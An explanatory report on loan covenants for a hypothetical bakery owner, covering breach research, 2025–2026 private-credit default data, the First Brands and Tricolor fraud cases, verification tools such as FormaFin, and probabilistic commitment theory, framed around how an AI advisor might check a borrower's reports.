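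Suppose that bakeries with coverage between 1.20 and 1.25 spend an average of $8,000 on equipment in the following year, while those between 1.25 and 1.30 spend $12,000. Away from the 1.25 limit, spending rises by $1,000 for every extra 0.05 of coverage. So $1,000 of the $4,000 gap is due to better financial health, and the other $3,000 is due to the breach.

Comparing bakeries just above the limit with those just below it works only if borrowers can't choose which side they land on. If some owners adjust their accounts to reach 1.25, the two groups will differ in more than luck. The comparison also provides little evidence about a bakery whose coverage has fallen to 0.8.

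Chava and Roberts used this comparison in 2008 and found that companies reduced capital spending after a breach. Roberts and Sufi found in 2009 that companies also took on less new debt. In 2012, Nini, Smith and Sufi found that companies in breach paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often, and that their performance then improved. Griffin and colleagues interpreted the improvement as a sign that the changes were good for the companies on average. Some of the improvement could also be a natural recovery after an unusually bad year.

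A bakery might benefit less, because if the owner breaches while her second shop is half finished, a bank that limits her capital spending could leave her paying rent on premises she can't open. Coverage is most likely to fall in the months before the new shop earns anything, which is also when a limit on spending would do the most damage. An agent should therefore ask when she will spend the money as well as how much.

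Even a breach the bank waives can affect the owner's next loan. Imbierowicz et al. found that after a breach, companies paid an average of 0.18 percentage points more on new loans, which would be $720 a year on $400,000. Lenders also used more covenants of the type the company had breached, with tighter limits. For the owner, a tighter limit could matter more than the extra interest. If the required ratio were 1.35, her cash flow could fall by only $15,000 before she breached it, instead of $25,000.

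### When the lender is in trouble

Whether a lender waives a breach depends partly on the lender's finances. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Chodorow-Reich and Falato on the 2008 financial crisis, when 37 percent of companies had their credit lines cut after a breach. Lenders in worse financial health were more likely to cut credit, even when the borrower was healthy.

This weakens the distinction between true and false alarms. If a struggling bank cuts a sound company's credit after a breach, the breach counts as a true alarm even though the trouble was at the bank. The owner also should not expect the average waiver rate to apply when she needs a waiver, because a recession that empties her shop could leave her bank short of money too.

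An agent can't tell from the borrower's accounts how readily the bank would waive a breach in a recession, but it can ask whether another bank would refinance the loan and how long that would take.

### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

The public-company data end in 2019. More recent figures mainly cover *private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds and other nonbank lenders, often to companies that private equity firms own. Much of this information comes from firms that value these loans or advise on them.

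*The Lincoln Private Market Index*, a quarterly release from the investment bank Lincoln International, put the US covenant default rate at 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 3.1 percent in the first quarter and below the six-year average of 3.9 percent. The rate gives larger loans more weight, so defaults by small borrowers have little effect on it.

A low default rate can also understate how many borrowers are in trouble. A lender that expects a breach may agree not to test the covenant for a while, which is called a *covenant holiday*. Lincoln's European covenant default rate reached a record 3.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. CreditSights' *Holidays to Headwinds*, an interview with Lincoln's Nick Baldwin, splits that figure into 3.4 percent on covenant holidays and 0.5 percent in actual default. Without the holidays, the reported rate would have been about one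 eighth as high.

A lender can also amend the loan. Lincoln International's *The Lincoln Private Market Index Ends the Year with its Slowest Quarter* reported that the US rate stayed at 3.2 percent in late 2025 while amendments rose 13 percent in one quarter. Mergers & Acquisitions' *How to Measure Trouble in 'Performing' Private Debt* (2026) suggests that reporting on private credit may come to focus less on defaults than on how often lenders have to amend loans.

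Reed Smith's *Shadow defaults*, a law firm article, describes private equity owners who keep a company in compliance by putting in money that counts as earnings in the covenant test. The company passes while running short of cash, which makes breach rates less informative. The clause that allows this could still help a bakery. If coverage fell to 1.2, the owner could put in $5,000 from her reserve to bring it back to 1.25. Under her present terms, none of her $60,000 reserve counts in the test. An agent could suggest that she ask for such a clause, though a bank might well refuse or limit how often she could use it.

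Another concession is to let the borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, known as *payment in kind* or PIK. Some loans allow this from the start, so Lincoln counts only loans where it began later and treats their share as a "shadow default rate". According to Fortune (2026), this rate rose from 2.5 percent in late 2021 to 6.4 percent in late 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 6.2 percent, more than twice the covenant default rate. Houlihan Lokey (2026), another investment bank, found that PIK added after signing made up only 1.6 percent of all interest. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of loans and the second is a share of interest dollars.

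Lincoln advises private equity firms on buying and selling companies and earns fees for valuing their investments, so it benefits from confidence in this market. Its description of credit conditions as "broadly healthy" deserves less weight than its numbers, some of which are unflattering. Lincoln reports that in the first half of 2026, lenders took over companies that owed them $22.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Houlihan Lokey does similar work and has a similar incentive.

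Conditions seem to have worsened in the third quarter. Lincoln International's *The Lincoln Private Market Index Rises 2.8% in Q3* (2026) reported that earnings were still growing but credit risks "continue to surface". Noto's *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (2026) reported that Houlihan Lokey's default rate rose from 2.5 to 3.7 percent of borrowers between June and September. This rate includes covenant breaches and missed payments, and about 98 percent of the increase was related to covenants. Chris Cessna of Houlihan Lokey called a covenant breach an early warning that often ends in a waiver or amendment.

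The rating agency Fitch uses a different definition of default, which counts bankruptcies and cases where a lender restructures the debt or gives a struggling borrower more time to repay. Its default rate for the previous 12 months reached a record 6.3 percent in August 2026 (Noto, 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). Extensions for struggling borrowers made up 45 percent of that month's defaults, according to a Chinese commentary on the figures (周, 2026, *美国私人信贷违约创纪录意味着什么*). Many of these companies might have counted as performing under a definition based only on missed payments.

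### From large companies to a bakery

All these borrowers are much larger than the bakery, whose cash flow is $150,000. Griffin and colleagues left out companies with less than $10 million in assets. Companies in the smallest group that Noto describes have annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of cash flow) of $10 million to $20 million.

Smaller borrowers in these samples default more often. GlobeSt (2026) reported that among companies whose private loans Fitch monitors, 15.8 percent of those with EBITDA of $25 million or less defaulted in 2025, compared with less than 4 percent of those with EBITDA above $100 million. The table shows how much the rate varies with borrower size and with what is counted.

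| Borrowers | What counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public companies, 2012–2019 | Any covenant breach reported in a year | About 5% | Griffin and colleagues |
| US private companies, second quarter of 2026 | Covenant default, weighted by loan size | 2.7% | Lincoln International |
| Private-credit borrowers with EBITDA under $100 million, third quarter of 2026 | Covenant breach or missed payment, by number of borrowers | 5.0% | Noto |
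| Private-credit borrowers, year to August 2026 | Bankruptcy, restructuring or extension under stress | 6.3% | Noto |
| Private-credit borrowers with EBITDA up to $25 million, 2025 | Bankruptcy or restructuring | 15.8% | GlobeSt |

The bakery's risk of a breach is therefore probably higher than 5 percent a year, but extending the public-company trend to a business this small won't give the right figure. The public-company rate fell partly because small companies, which have always had tighter covenants, became a smaller share of the sample. The smallest size group went from about half of the sample in 1997 to less than a tenth in 2019, so the late-1990s rates may be a better guide for the owner than the recent ones.

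The bank's response may differ too. Griffin and colleagues think large borrowers get looser covenants because their loans are costly to renegotiate. A local bank that holds the whole loan can settle a breach in one meeting, so it can set a tight limit and waive many of the breaches that follow. Breaches and waivers could be more common among bakeries than among public companies.

Noto reports that among borrowers with EBITDA of $10 million to $20 million, 18 percent had lost more than a quarter of it since their loans began, compared with 8 percent in the next size group up. The bakery would be in breach after losing one sixth of its cash flow. If its results vary as much as those of the smaller companies, its chance of reaching that point during the loan is probably above 18 percent.

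The bakery's own accounts are a better place to start. Suppose its annual cash flow has averaged $150,000 with a standard deviation of $25,000. The limit of $125,000 is then one standard deviation below the average, so the bakery's slack is midway between the public-company averages for the late 1990s and the 2010s. If cash flow follows a bell curve, it will fall below the limit in about 16 percent of years. A second shop adds rent and wages that the owner must pay however little it sells. If that raises the standard deviation to $40,000, cash flow will fall below the limit in about 27 percent of years.

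These estimates are rough because a few years of accounts give only a vague idea of how much cash flow varies, and the average will change once the new shop opens. The owner may also be able to avoid a breach by cutting costs when she sees one coming. The estimates cover only the covenant, not her promise to keep the reserve.

The borrower could reduce her risk of breach by negotiating a lower ratio. If the bank accepted 1.10, the figure in the Minnesota guide's sample clause, her cash flow could fall by $40,000 before she was in breach. With a standard deviation of $25,000 in cash flow, she would breach in about 5 percent of years instead of 16 percent. Over three independent years, her chance of at least one breach would drop from 41 percent to about 16 percent. She can ask for the lower ratio before she signs, while the bank still wants her business.

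## Whether reported compliance can be believed

During the loan, the bank learns the bakery's coverage ratio mainly from certificates that the owner signs. An AI agent that asks in the eighth month whether the reserve is intact has the same problem, because the answer comes from the person whose compliance it is checking.

A promise is about what the owner will do, while a report, such as "the $60,000 is still there", is about what she has already done. Independent evidence, such as a balance the agent reads directly from the bank, is about the same facts as a report but comes from a source she doesn't control.

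Honest people often break promises because their plans change, but an owner who makes a false report must either be lying or not have looked. Suppose that by the eighth month 60 of 100 owners still have their $60,000 reserve and 40 have spent it. If all 60 say it is intact, and 20 of the others say so too, 75 percent of the owners who report an intact reserve still have it. If the agent asks for a bank statement showing $60,000, and all 60 can produce one but only 4 of the 40 spenders can, that share rises to 94 percent.

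Whether a report can be believed also depends on who receives it. A copy of the certificate that the owner signed for the bank is better evidence of her coverage ratio than the same figure typed into a chat, because lying to a bank on a loan document can be a crime and there is no penalty for lying to a chatbot.

### What First Brands' financiers saw

First Brands was an American car parts supplier with reported sales of about $5 billion a year. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. It then declared $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), a press release from federal prosecutors in New York.

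Some of its money came from *factoring*, the sale of unpaid invoices. If a chain of garages owes a supplier $100,000 for brake pads and has 60 days to pay, a finance company (the factor) can pay the supplier most of the $100,000 now and collect all of it from the chain later. The factor is safe only if the invoice is real, the amount is right and nobody else has bought it.

The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Martin De Luca, as examiner. In April 2026 he reported "widespread fraud" against the factors, whom First Brands owed an estimated $2.3 billion. Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* describes his findings. First Brands' staff typed invoice data into spreadsheets and uploaded them to PrimeRevenue's online platform. The factors typically did not see the invoices or compare the data with First Brands' own database. One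 of them, Leucadia, relied on the platform's figures when it bought invoices. PrimeRevenue, which nobody accuses of wrongdoing, says it supplies the technology and does not verify invoices.

De Luca listed three missing controls: real-time oversight, independent verification and checks built into the computer systems. In Europe, by contrast, banks that bought invoices often drew the data directly from a company's accounting system. Witnesses told him that this would quickly have exposed any mismatch between reported invoices and real trade. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after seeing problems in the information it gave them.

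How the money moved mattered as much as the data. The garages paid First Brands, which was supposed to pass the cash on to the factors. De Luca found that this let First Brands repay Leucadia with money from new factoring instead of from customers. In costly state verification, a lender takes payment in full as proof that the borrower can pay, but First Brands' punctual payments proved only that someone else was still buying its invoices.

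Some of the arrangements cost First Brands 20 to 30 percent a year, which was another warning. At 25 percent, getting $100,000 sixty days early costs about $4,000, a lot for money that a sound customer will soon pay anyway.

Leucadia's own investors also relied on a report. Two funds that invested $25 million allege in a lawsuit that Leucadia gave them documents showing that it controlled the repayments, when at First Brands it did not. Jefferies, which owns Leucadia, denies fraud. An agent could make the investors' mistake by assuming that the bank has checked the bakery's figures simply because it is a bank.

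### Findings, admissions and allegations

De Luca reached his conclusions without finishing his investigation. Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy* explains that he called the report interim because he had used up his $7 million budget, and in June the judge refused to raise it. Patrick James, the company's founder, calls the report one-sided and says it identifies no document that shows wrongdoing by him.

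Two other executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors, as *Trucks, Parts, Service* reports. One of them, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, told a judge that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and pledged the same collateral more than once, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026).

The charges against James himself are still unproven. Prosecutors say that he and his brother Edward directed the fraud, that some invoices described sales that never took place, and that employees kept "bridge" files comparing the true accounts with the altered ones. Both brothers have pleaded not guilty. Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the judge's August decision to reject the company's bankruptcy plan did not resolve the criminal case or the company's civil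 claims.

Whoever was to blame, the lesson for an adviser is that a borrower's documents need checking. Nelson Mullins describes certificates and invoice lists that a borrower prepares as "representations, not proof". It recommends matching them to shipping records and bank receipts, and asking the customers whether they owe the money. Zaks, who writes on invoice financing, adds that even a complete file cannot show that a debt exists or that only one financier has bought it.

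Audited accounts are only a partial check, because the borrower usually chooses the auditor. *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026), also from Bloomberg Law, reports De Luca's finding that First Brands picked its auditor so that it could "do what we want". He also found that the company paid bonuses to employees whose accounting adjustments inflated its profit margins. He had not finished examining the auditor's work.

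Lenders' request for evidence helped to end First Brands' borrowing. According to Global Trade Review's *First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory*, the company tried to refinance its debts in 2025 but paused in August, when potential lenders asked for a quality of earnings report. In such a report, outside accountants examine whether a company's profits are real and likely to last. An honest company of that size can usually supply one, so failing to do so is informative in the same way as a bakery owner's refusal to promise.

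### The same collateral twice

Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent buyers the money, went bankrupt in the same month. It had borrowed against these loans. Prosecutors allege in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* that by August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but held only about $1.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Auto Bankruptcies Show ‘Astounding’ Lapses in Loan Paper Trail* (2025) reports that in an early review of some 70,000 active loans, about 40 percent shared a vehicle number and other details with at least one other loan.

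Two finance executives pleaded guilty in December 2025, and Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse* reports that the former chief operating officer has since pleaded guilty too. The founder, Daniel Chu, is contesting the case. Prosecutors quote a secretly recorded call in which he worried that an auditor might say, "pull this up on your screen, right, that would be a problem."

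A borrower who pledges the same collateral twice can deceive even a careful lender. Suppose Tricolor pledged one genuine $15,000 car loan to two banks. Each bank could read the contract, call the customer and find nothing wrong. The banks would discover the double pledge only by comparing their lists of collateral or searching a register of lenders' claims.

An agent could misjudge the bakery's reserve in the same way even if nothing is forged. Suppose a genuine statement shows $60,000, but the owner owes $18,000 of it in sales tax next month and has offered the landlord $20,000 as a deposit. That leaves $22,000 for a slump. The agent should therefore ask whether the money is there and what else it has to pay for.

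### Borrowers just inside the limit

Most borrowers don't invent invoices, but they may adjust their figures to stay within a covenant. Accounting researchers call this idea the *debt covenant hypothesis*. Suppose the bakery's cash flow is $124,000, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.24. If the owner records a $1,500 oven repair in January instead of December, the ratio rises to 1.255 and she passes.

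A lender can check whether borrowers are nudging their results to stay within a covenant by plotting how far each one is from its limit. Without nudging, the numbers of borrowers just inside and just outside the limit should be similar. If a lender would expect 30 on each side but sees 45 just inside and 15 just outside, about a third of the 45 have probably moved across. *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) uses a large database of corporate loans that includes the actual covenants, and reports clear support for the hypothesis that managers act to avoid breaching them.

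Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the work in *A Reexamination of the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* and got consistent results, although these were sensitive to the width of the chart's bars. The pattern also held overall for 2000 to 2019, but not among the most common financial covenants. Griffin and colleagues found that reports just inside the limit did not become more common. This is compatible with both studies because it concerns a change in manipulation, not its level.

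Clustering doesn't prove that anyone cheated. An owner at 1.24 in November can reach 1.25 honestly by putting off a new mixer or chasing customers who owe her money. Still, a reported ratio of 1.26 should reassure an agent less than one of 1.40, and the difference in cash flow is only part of the reason. The agent can ask for figures from the months on either side of the test date, because a bill that the owner moved out of December will turn up in January.

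### How closely banks watch small borrowers

Banks often don't ask small borrowers to report on their finances. In *Financial Statements as Monitoring Mechanisms*, Minnis and Sutherland (2017) examined records of what banks requested from small commercial borrowers after making a loan, and found that the banks asked for financial statements on only half the loans. The average loan was $242,835, according to Chicago Booth, so these borrowers were fairly similar to the bakery.

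Banks paid most attention to borrowers of middling risk. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #8* puts the rate of regular requests at 58 percent for the middle fifth of borrowers by risk and in the mid-forties for the safest and riskiest fifths. The rate for statements during the year was 37 percent for the middle fifth and under 20 percent for the safest and riskiest. This pattern fits the economist Douglas Diamond's theory that safe borrowers already have a reputation to protect, while very risky ones have so little to lose that monitoring doesn't change their behavior, so lenders charge them more or lend them less.

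A bank that doesn't ask for financial statements may still monitor the borrower in other ways, such as through tax returns. But Minnis, Sutherland and Vetter (2023) examined 3 million statements from commercial borrowers and found that banks' use of *attested* statements, on which an outside accountant has reported, fell almost continuously over two decades. They attribute part of the decline to new technology. An agent should therefore ask the owner which documents the bank requires and when it last requested them before relying on the bank to notice a problem.

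### Keeping the reserve where the lender can see it

A bank has another source of information if the borrower keeps her current account there. In *Transactions Accounts and Loan Monitoring*, Mester, Nakamura and Renault (2007) studied monthly and yearly records of small-business borrowers at a Canadian bank. Borrowers whose loans later ran into trouble had more often borrowed more than their collateral was worth. The account gave the bank continuous data that other lenders could get only at a cost. The study concerns trouble with loans, not promises about savings, but the same data would show a withdrawal from a reserve on the day it happened.

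Some loan agreements use this by requiring a *compensating balance*, a deposit that the borrower must keep at the lending bank. If the bakery's loan required a $60,000 compensating balance, the bank could observe and enforce the promise about the reserve, which otherwise only the owner can check.

The cost of the deposit depends on where the money comes from. The owner already has the $60,000 and plans to keep it, so leaving it on deposit without interest costs her only what it could earn elsewhere. At 3 percent, that is $1,800 a year. If she had to take the deposit out of her $400,000 loan, she would pay $32,000 a year, at 8 percent, for the use of $340,000, an effective rate of 9.4 percent.

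The wording of the clause also matters. If it requires an average balance, she could hold $120,000 for half the month and nothing for the other half. If it requires a strict minimum, she can't use the reserve when she needs it. The bank can also usually take a deposit to cover a debt in default, possibly in the week when wages are due. An agent that suggests a compensating balance should also suggest that she ask for the right to withdraw from it to pay loan instalments and wages. The agent still won't see the balance unless she shares it.

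### What software can check

Software can now do much of the work of checking a compliance certificate, but language models that simply read the covenant and the figures still make mistakes, most often close to the limit. Hall and Eiers (2026) found in *FormaFin* that a large open model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the borrower had 20 percent headroom, but only 52 percent when the borrower was 1 to 5 percent past the limit. It usually noticed the breach but miscalculated its size.

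FormaFin uses a language model for only one job, translating each covenant into a formula. A *solver*, a program that handles logic and arithmetic exactly, then applies the formula to every new certificate. The bakery's covenant would become:

cash flow ≥ 1.25 × debt service

If the bakery has $150,000 of cash flow and $100,000 of debt service, the solver returns "comply", with a cushion of 16.7 percent before a breach. If cash flow is $120,000 and debt service is the same, it returns "breach". If the certificate leaves out the debt service, it returns "undetermined", because the bakery could be on either side of the limit. Where a covenant limits debt, the solver also calculates how much more the borrower could borrow.

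Hall and Eiers had no library of correct formulas to train on, so they used the limits stated in the covenants. A stronger model first translated 1,000 clauses into formulas, and they trained a small model on the 789 translations that passed several checks. They then trained the small model on other clauses, using the solver to test its formulas just inside, exactly at and just outside each limit. For a covenant that caps debt at 3.0 times earnings, a correct formula accepts 2.94 and 3.00 and rejects 3.06. The more tests a formula passed, the higher its reward.

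In everyday use, two separately trained models each translate every clause into a formula, and the solver tries to prove that the two formulas always give the same answer. If it can't, an analyst reads the clause.

The test used 143 covenants from real loan agreements and 2,527 questions about invented certificates. A small model trained this way scored 94.8 percent. When models read the clauses directly, the untrained version of the small model scored 64.8 percent and the best open model scored 88.8 percent. Two trained models agreed on 92 percent of the clauses. Accuracy was 98.4 percent on those clauses and 38.4 percent on the rest, so disagreement between the models is a good reason to have a person review the clause.

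The commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97 percent by reading directly, though it had helped write the reference answers. FormaFin's formulas caught about 96 percent of the model's remaining mistakes. For a lender with access to such a model, the main benefit of a formula is probably that people can inspect it once and reuse it every quarter.

The method has weaknesses. The selection favoured simpler covenants, and most of the agreements date from 1996 to 2008. Of 397 formulas that gave the correct result for every test certificate, 50 still differed from the reference, nearly always because they applied a covenant before its start date. This error could matter to the bakery if the bank agreed to start testing only after the second shop opened.

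Even a perfect formula shows only what follows from the reported figures. Suppose the bakery's true cash flow is $120,000, but the owner counts a $10,000 loan from her brother as takings. The solver correctly proves that $130,000 complies, but the bakery is in breach. An agent that reports the result as "verified" would make her mistake more credible. It should write "complies if cash flow was $130,000" and say who supplied that number.

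An answer such as "undetermined" is useful because it stops the software from filling a gap with a guess. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank with a similar verdict, "missing information". The prototype checked 11 real applications against 36 of the bank's lending rules and gave that verdict in 25 of 396 checks, mostly because a rule referred to documents it couldn't open. It flagged 11 of 13 known exceptions to the rules. In one of the two it missed, the new loan had no covenants, but the application listed some from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. The prototype also raised false alarms, so a person still needs to check its findings.

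### Evidence about the bakery's reserve

The table ranks what an agent could ask for, from the easiest to fake to the hardest. The costs are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Cost to the owner | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Her word that the money is there | Nothing | She can lie, or guess without looking |
| A screenshot of the balance | A minute | She can edit the image |
| One monthly statement | A few minutes | She can edit the file, or borrow $60,000 for a few days |
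| Twelve monthly statements | Half an hour and some privacy | She would have to alter a year of entries consistently |
| A letter that her accountant sends directly | A few hundred dollars | The accountant may have relied on papers she supplied |
| Read-only access to the account | Ten minutes to set up, and more privacy | The money may be borrowed, or owed to someone else |
| A compensating balance, with read-only access for the agent | About $1,800 a year and some freedom to spend | The money may still be borrowed or owed elsewhere |

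Stronger evidence doesn't always cost more. Read-only access is cheaper than the accountant's letter and harder to fake, and it lets the agent keep checking after she grants it. The compensating balance adds little to what the agent can see, so it is worth the extra cost only if she also wants the bank to stop her from spending the money.

None of these shows what she owes elsewhere. A credit report and a list of tax bills due in the next few months would show most of it. The more a better answer could change the agent's advice, the further down the table it should go. If she would be wise to sign either way, it has no reason to ask for a year of statements.

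Before the loan, the agent can sensibly start by asking for twelve statements, because they also show how she has treated her savings. If she refuses, the agent should consider her reasons before it lowers its estimate. First Brands' prospective lenders asked for something companies routinely provide, but many honest people would hesitate to show a chatbot every payment they have made. She could black out the payees' names and leave the dates, amounts and balances, which are all the agent needs.

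## Why a promise to maintain something is hard to plan around

The bakery's plan depends on the owner leaving $60,000 alone for 36 months. Programs that plan together depend on each other in a similar way, as when one robot's route needs another robot to leave a door open. Researchers have found that a promise to keep something as it is is much harder for planners to handle than a promise to bring something about, although the two look almost the same when written down.

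### The life of a commitment

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment by its debtor, its creditor, the group they both belong to and the condition that fulfils it. The group matters because it can settle disputes. Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of eBay, which might penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods. The essay also gives commitments an antecedent (the "if") and a consequent (what the debtor then owes).

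Singh's *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), a set of lecture slides, describes a buyer who commits to pay if the seller provides the goods. The commitment is active but conditional until the goods arrive. It then becomes *detached*, meaning that the buyer owes the money unconditionally. It is satisfied when the buyer pays and violated if the buyer never does. The bakery's covenant is likewise conditional until the bank lends the $400,000, and detached from then on.

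A commitment can also end early. In Singh's 1999 scheme, the debtor can cancel it or the creditor can release the debtor from it. Singh considered the rules for revoking a commitment as important as the conditions for satisfying it. The bakery owner can release herself from her promise about the reserve because she is both its debtor and its creditor. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith require the debtor and creditor to be different, so by their definition she hasn't made a commitment. If she had made the promise to her business partner, she would need him to release her.

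Another difference is that the owner can break her promise in any month, but nobody can call it kept until month 36. The buyer can keep his on any day up to the deadline, and the seller can call it broken only after that.

### Promising for someone else

*Promise theory* describes systems whose parts decide for themselves what to do. Mark Burgess proposed it in 2004, while working on software that managed computers in data centres. Its basic rule is that "no agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself" (Burgess, 2026, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*).

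An AI agent can therefore promise the owner that it has checked her figures, but not that she will leave the reserve alone or that the landlord will finish by March. It may also be unable to keep promises about its own conduct, since language models sometimes promise things they cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) measures this failure.

*Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) treats "I will do this if that happens" as incomplete until somebody has also promised the "if". Advice such as "The second shop will pay for itself if the reserve lasts" therefore also needs the owner to promise that the reserve will last, and even then nothing is guaranteed.

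Burgess concludes that whoever relies on a promise is responsible for relying on it, and calls this the Downstream Principle. If a supplier lets you down, you could have found a second supplier or planned for the failure. This is a harsh way to assign blame, because Burgess applies it to people who get a bad answer from a chatbot, and many of them ask because they can't judge the matter themselves. The principle works better as a rule for the adviser. The agent relies on the owner's promise when it recommends the loan, so it should have a plan in case she breaks it.

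*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) separates promises from predictions. Whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on what the person who made it does. "I will hold the reserve" is the owner's promise, while "there is a 64 percent chance that you will" is the agent's prediction. The paper points out that people who hear a probability immediately ask how the speaker knows, whereas they accept a promise because they trust whoever made it. An agent that gives the owner a percentage should therefore say where it came from.

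### A date and a probability

Promises depend on many things that the person relying on them can't observe. Planning researchers often summarize these factors with two numbers, a date *T* and the probability *p* that the promised state holds on that date. They call the result a *probabilistic commitment*, the party that makes it the *provider*, and the party that plans around it the *recipient*. The owner's promise might be (36 months, 64 percent). She is the provider, and the agent, planning on her behalf, is the recipient.

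A provider who commits to a 64 percent chance that money will still be available on a given day, and acts in a way that gives that chance, has kept the commitment even if the money is gone. One failure is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. According to *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021), a recipient waiting for something to happen generally gains from an earlier date or a higher probability, while the provider prefers a later date or a lower probability because these leave it freer to pursue its own aims.

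Suppose a robot has to go through a door. If the door is closed, a second robot can commit to opening it by a certain time, which is an *achievement commitment*. If the door is open, the second robot can commit to leaving it open until a certain time, which is a *maintenance commitment*. In *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) imagine that the second robot needs to close the door to clean behind it. It can clean elsewhere first, but moving other doors might cause a draft that shuts this one. For the bakery's owner, opening and funding a reserve account is an achievement commitment, and holding the balance is a maintenance commitment.

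The provider's task is nearly identical in both cases. It looks for the plan that best serves its own aims, subject to one extra constraint:

- **Achievement:** Pr(open at *T*, given closed at the start) ≥ *p*
- **Maintenance:** Pr(open at *T*, given open at the start) ≥ *p*

Earlier researchers had noticed that programs coordinate less well on maintenance, and assumed that such commitments were harder to keep. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, instead attributed the problem to the recipient's limited information. The recipient knows the probability that the door will be open only at time *T*, and has to guess when it changes before then. That probability rises from zero to *p* under an achievement commitment and falls from one to *p* under a maintenance commitment.

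The guess about when a promise would break can matter more than *p*, the probability that it holds. Suppose two bakery owners each have a 64 percent chance of keeping their reserves for 36 months, so that (36 months, 64 percent) describes both, and each gains $30,000 if she succeeds. If the first owner spends her reserve, she does so in the first month, before she has signed a lease or drawn the loan, and she drops the plan and loses $3,000 in fees. If the second owner spends hers, she does so in month 20 and loses $70,000. On average, the first owner gains about $18,000 by going ahead, and the second loses $6,000.

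### Why caution works for only one kind

A cautious recipient of an achievement commitment can assume that the provider will fulfill it as late as promised, so any surprise will be a good one. Zhang and colleagues show how much a recipient can lose through this caution, using a walker on a line numbered 0 to 9. The walker starts at 3, three steps from the left end and six from the right, and loses 1 point for every step until it reaches either end. A gate stands between 0 and 1.

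Suppose the gate is closed, and the provider commits to opening it by step 6. The cautious walker assumes that it will open exactly then, so it couldn't reach the left end before step 7. It goes right, at a cost of 6. In fact the gate opens at step 2. By then the walker is at 5, closer to the right end, so it carries on. Had it known, it would have gone left and paid 3. Its caution cost 3, which is also the most that it could have cost:

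loss ≤ (best result if the gate were always open) − (best result if it were always closed)

Here that is −3 − (−6) = 3. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limit holds for every achievement commitment that meets their assumptions.

Suppose the gate is open, and the provider offers almost no assurance that it will still be open at step 4. It will close at step 4, so a walker that knew this would go straight to the left end and get there in 3 steps. But the cautious assumption for a maintenance commitment is that the gate will close at once, so the walker takes its first step right, to 4. It then finds the gate still open. Under its assumption, a gate still open after the first step will stay open until step 5, which is just long enough to walk the four steps back to the left end. The walker turns round, but the gate closes in front of it at step 4, when it is at 1.

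The right end is now eight steps away, and the exercise stops after ten. The walker's total penalty is 10, but it would have been 6 if the walker had ignored the gate from the beginning. The penalty is 7 more than on the best route, and that difference is more than twice the limit for achievement. In the 2020 version, which uses a longer line and rewards time spent at either end, the walker earns nothing. It could have earned 10 on the best route, or 6 by ignoring the gate.

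The worst time for the gate to close is just before the walker reaches it, when it has already made the trip. That time depends on the walker's route, so assuming the earliest possible failure isn't cautious. The bakery has the same problem. If the owner spent her reserve in the first week, she could still back out. Spending it would do the most harm after she had signed the lease and fitted out the shop, shortly before trade turned down. An agent that worried only about the first few months would relax just as she came to depend on the reserve.

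### Guessing when the promise will fail

Zhang and colleagues tried four other guesses about the timing. The recipient can assume that the door is open for as long as the commitment allows, or that the risk of a change is the same at every step. It can also plan for the date that would give it the worst result, or choose the date that minimises its greatest possible regret. None of the five guesses keeps the loss from a maintenance commitment within the limit. Zhang and colleagues believe that no guess can, but they haven't proved it.

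The walker example was designed to produce a bad outcome, so the paper also reports tests on randomly generated problems, with 2,500 pairs of providers and recipients in each of 12 settings. The table gives the lowest and highest average loss across the settings, as a percentage of the achievement limit.

| The recipient assumes that | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open for as short a time as possible | 0.01–0.4% | 0.01–23% |
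| The door is open for as long as possible | 3–38% | 5–50% |
| The risk of a change is the same at every step | 0.01–53% | 0.01–9% |
| The change comes on the date with the poorest result | 0.01–0.4% | 0.5–15% |
| The change comes on the date that minimises the greatest regret | 0.7–10% | 4–23% |

Simple pessimism lost almost nothing in any setting when the promise was to achieve something, but no approach was reliable when the promise was to maintain something. Optimism did worst, with losses of up to half the limit. Spreading the risk evenly had the smallest maximum loss, and it lost almost nothing when the two sides had picked the date and probability that suited the recipient best. An agent with no idea when the owner might spend her reserve could reasonably start by spreading the risk evenly.

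Losses also tended to be larger when the commitment was longer or a change was more likely. Both are concerns for a three-year promise with a 36 percent chance of failure.

### Naming more dates

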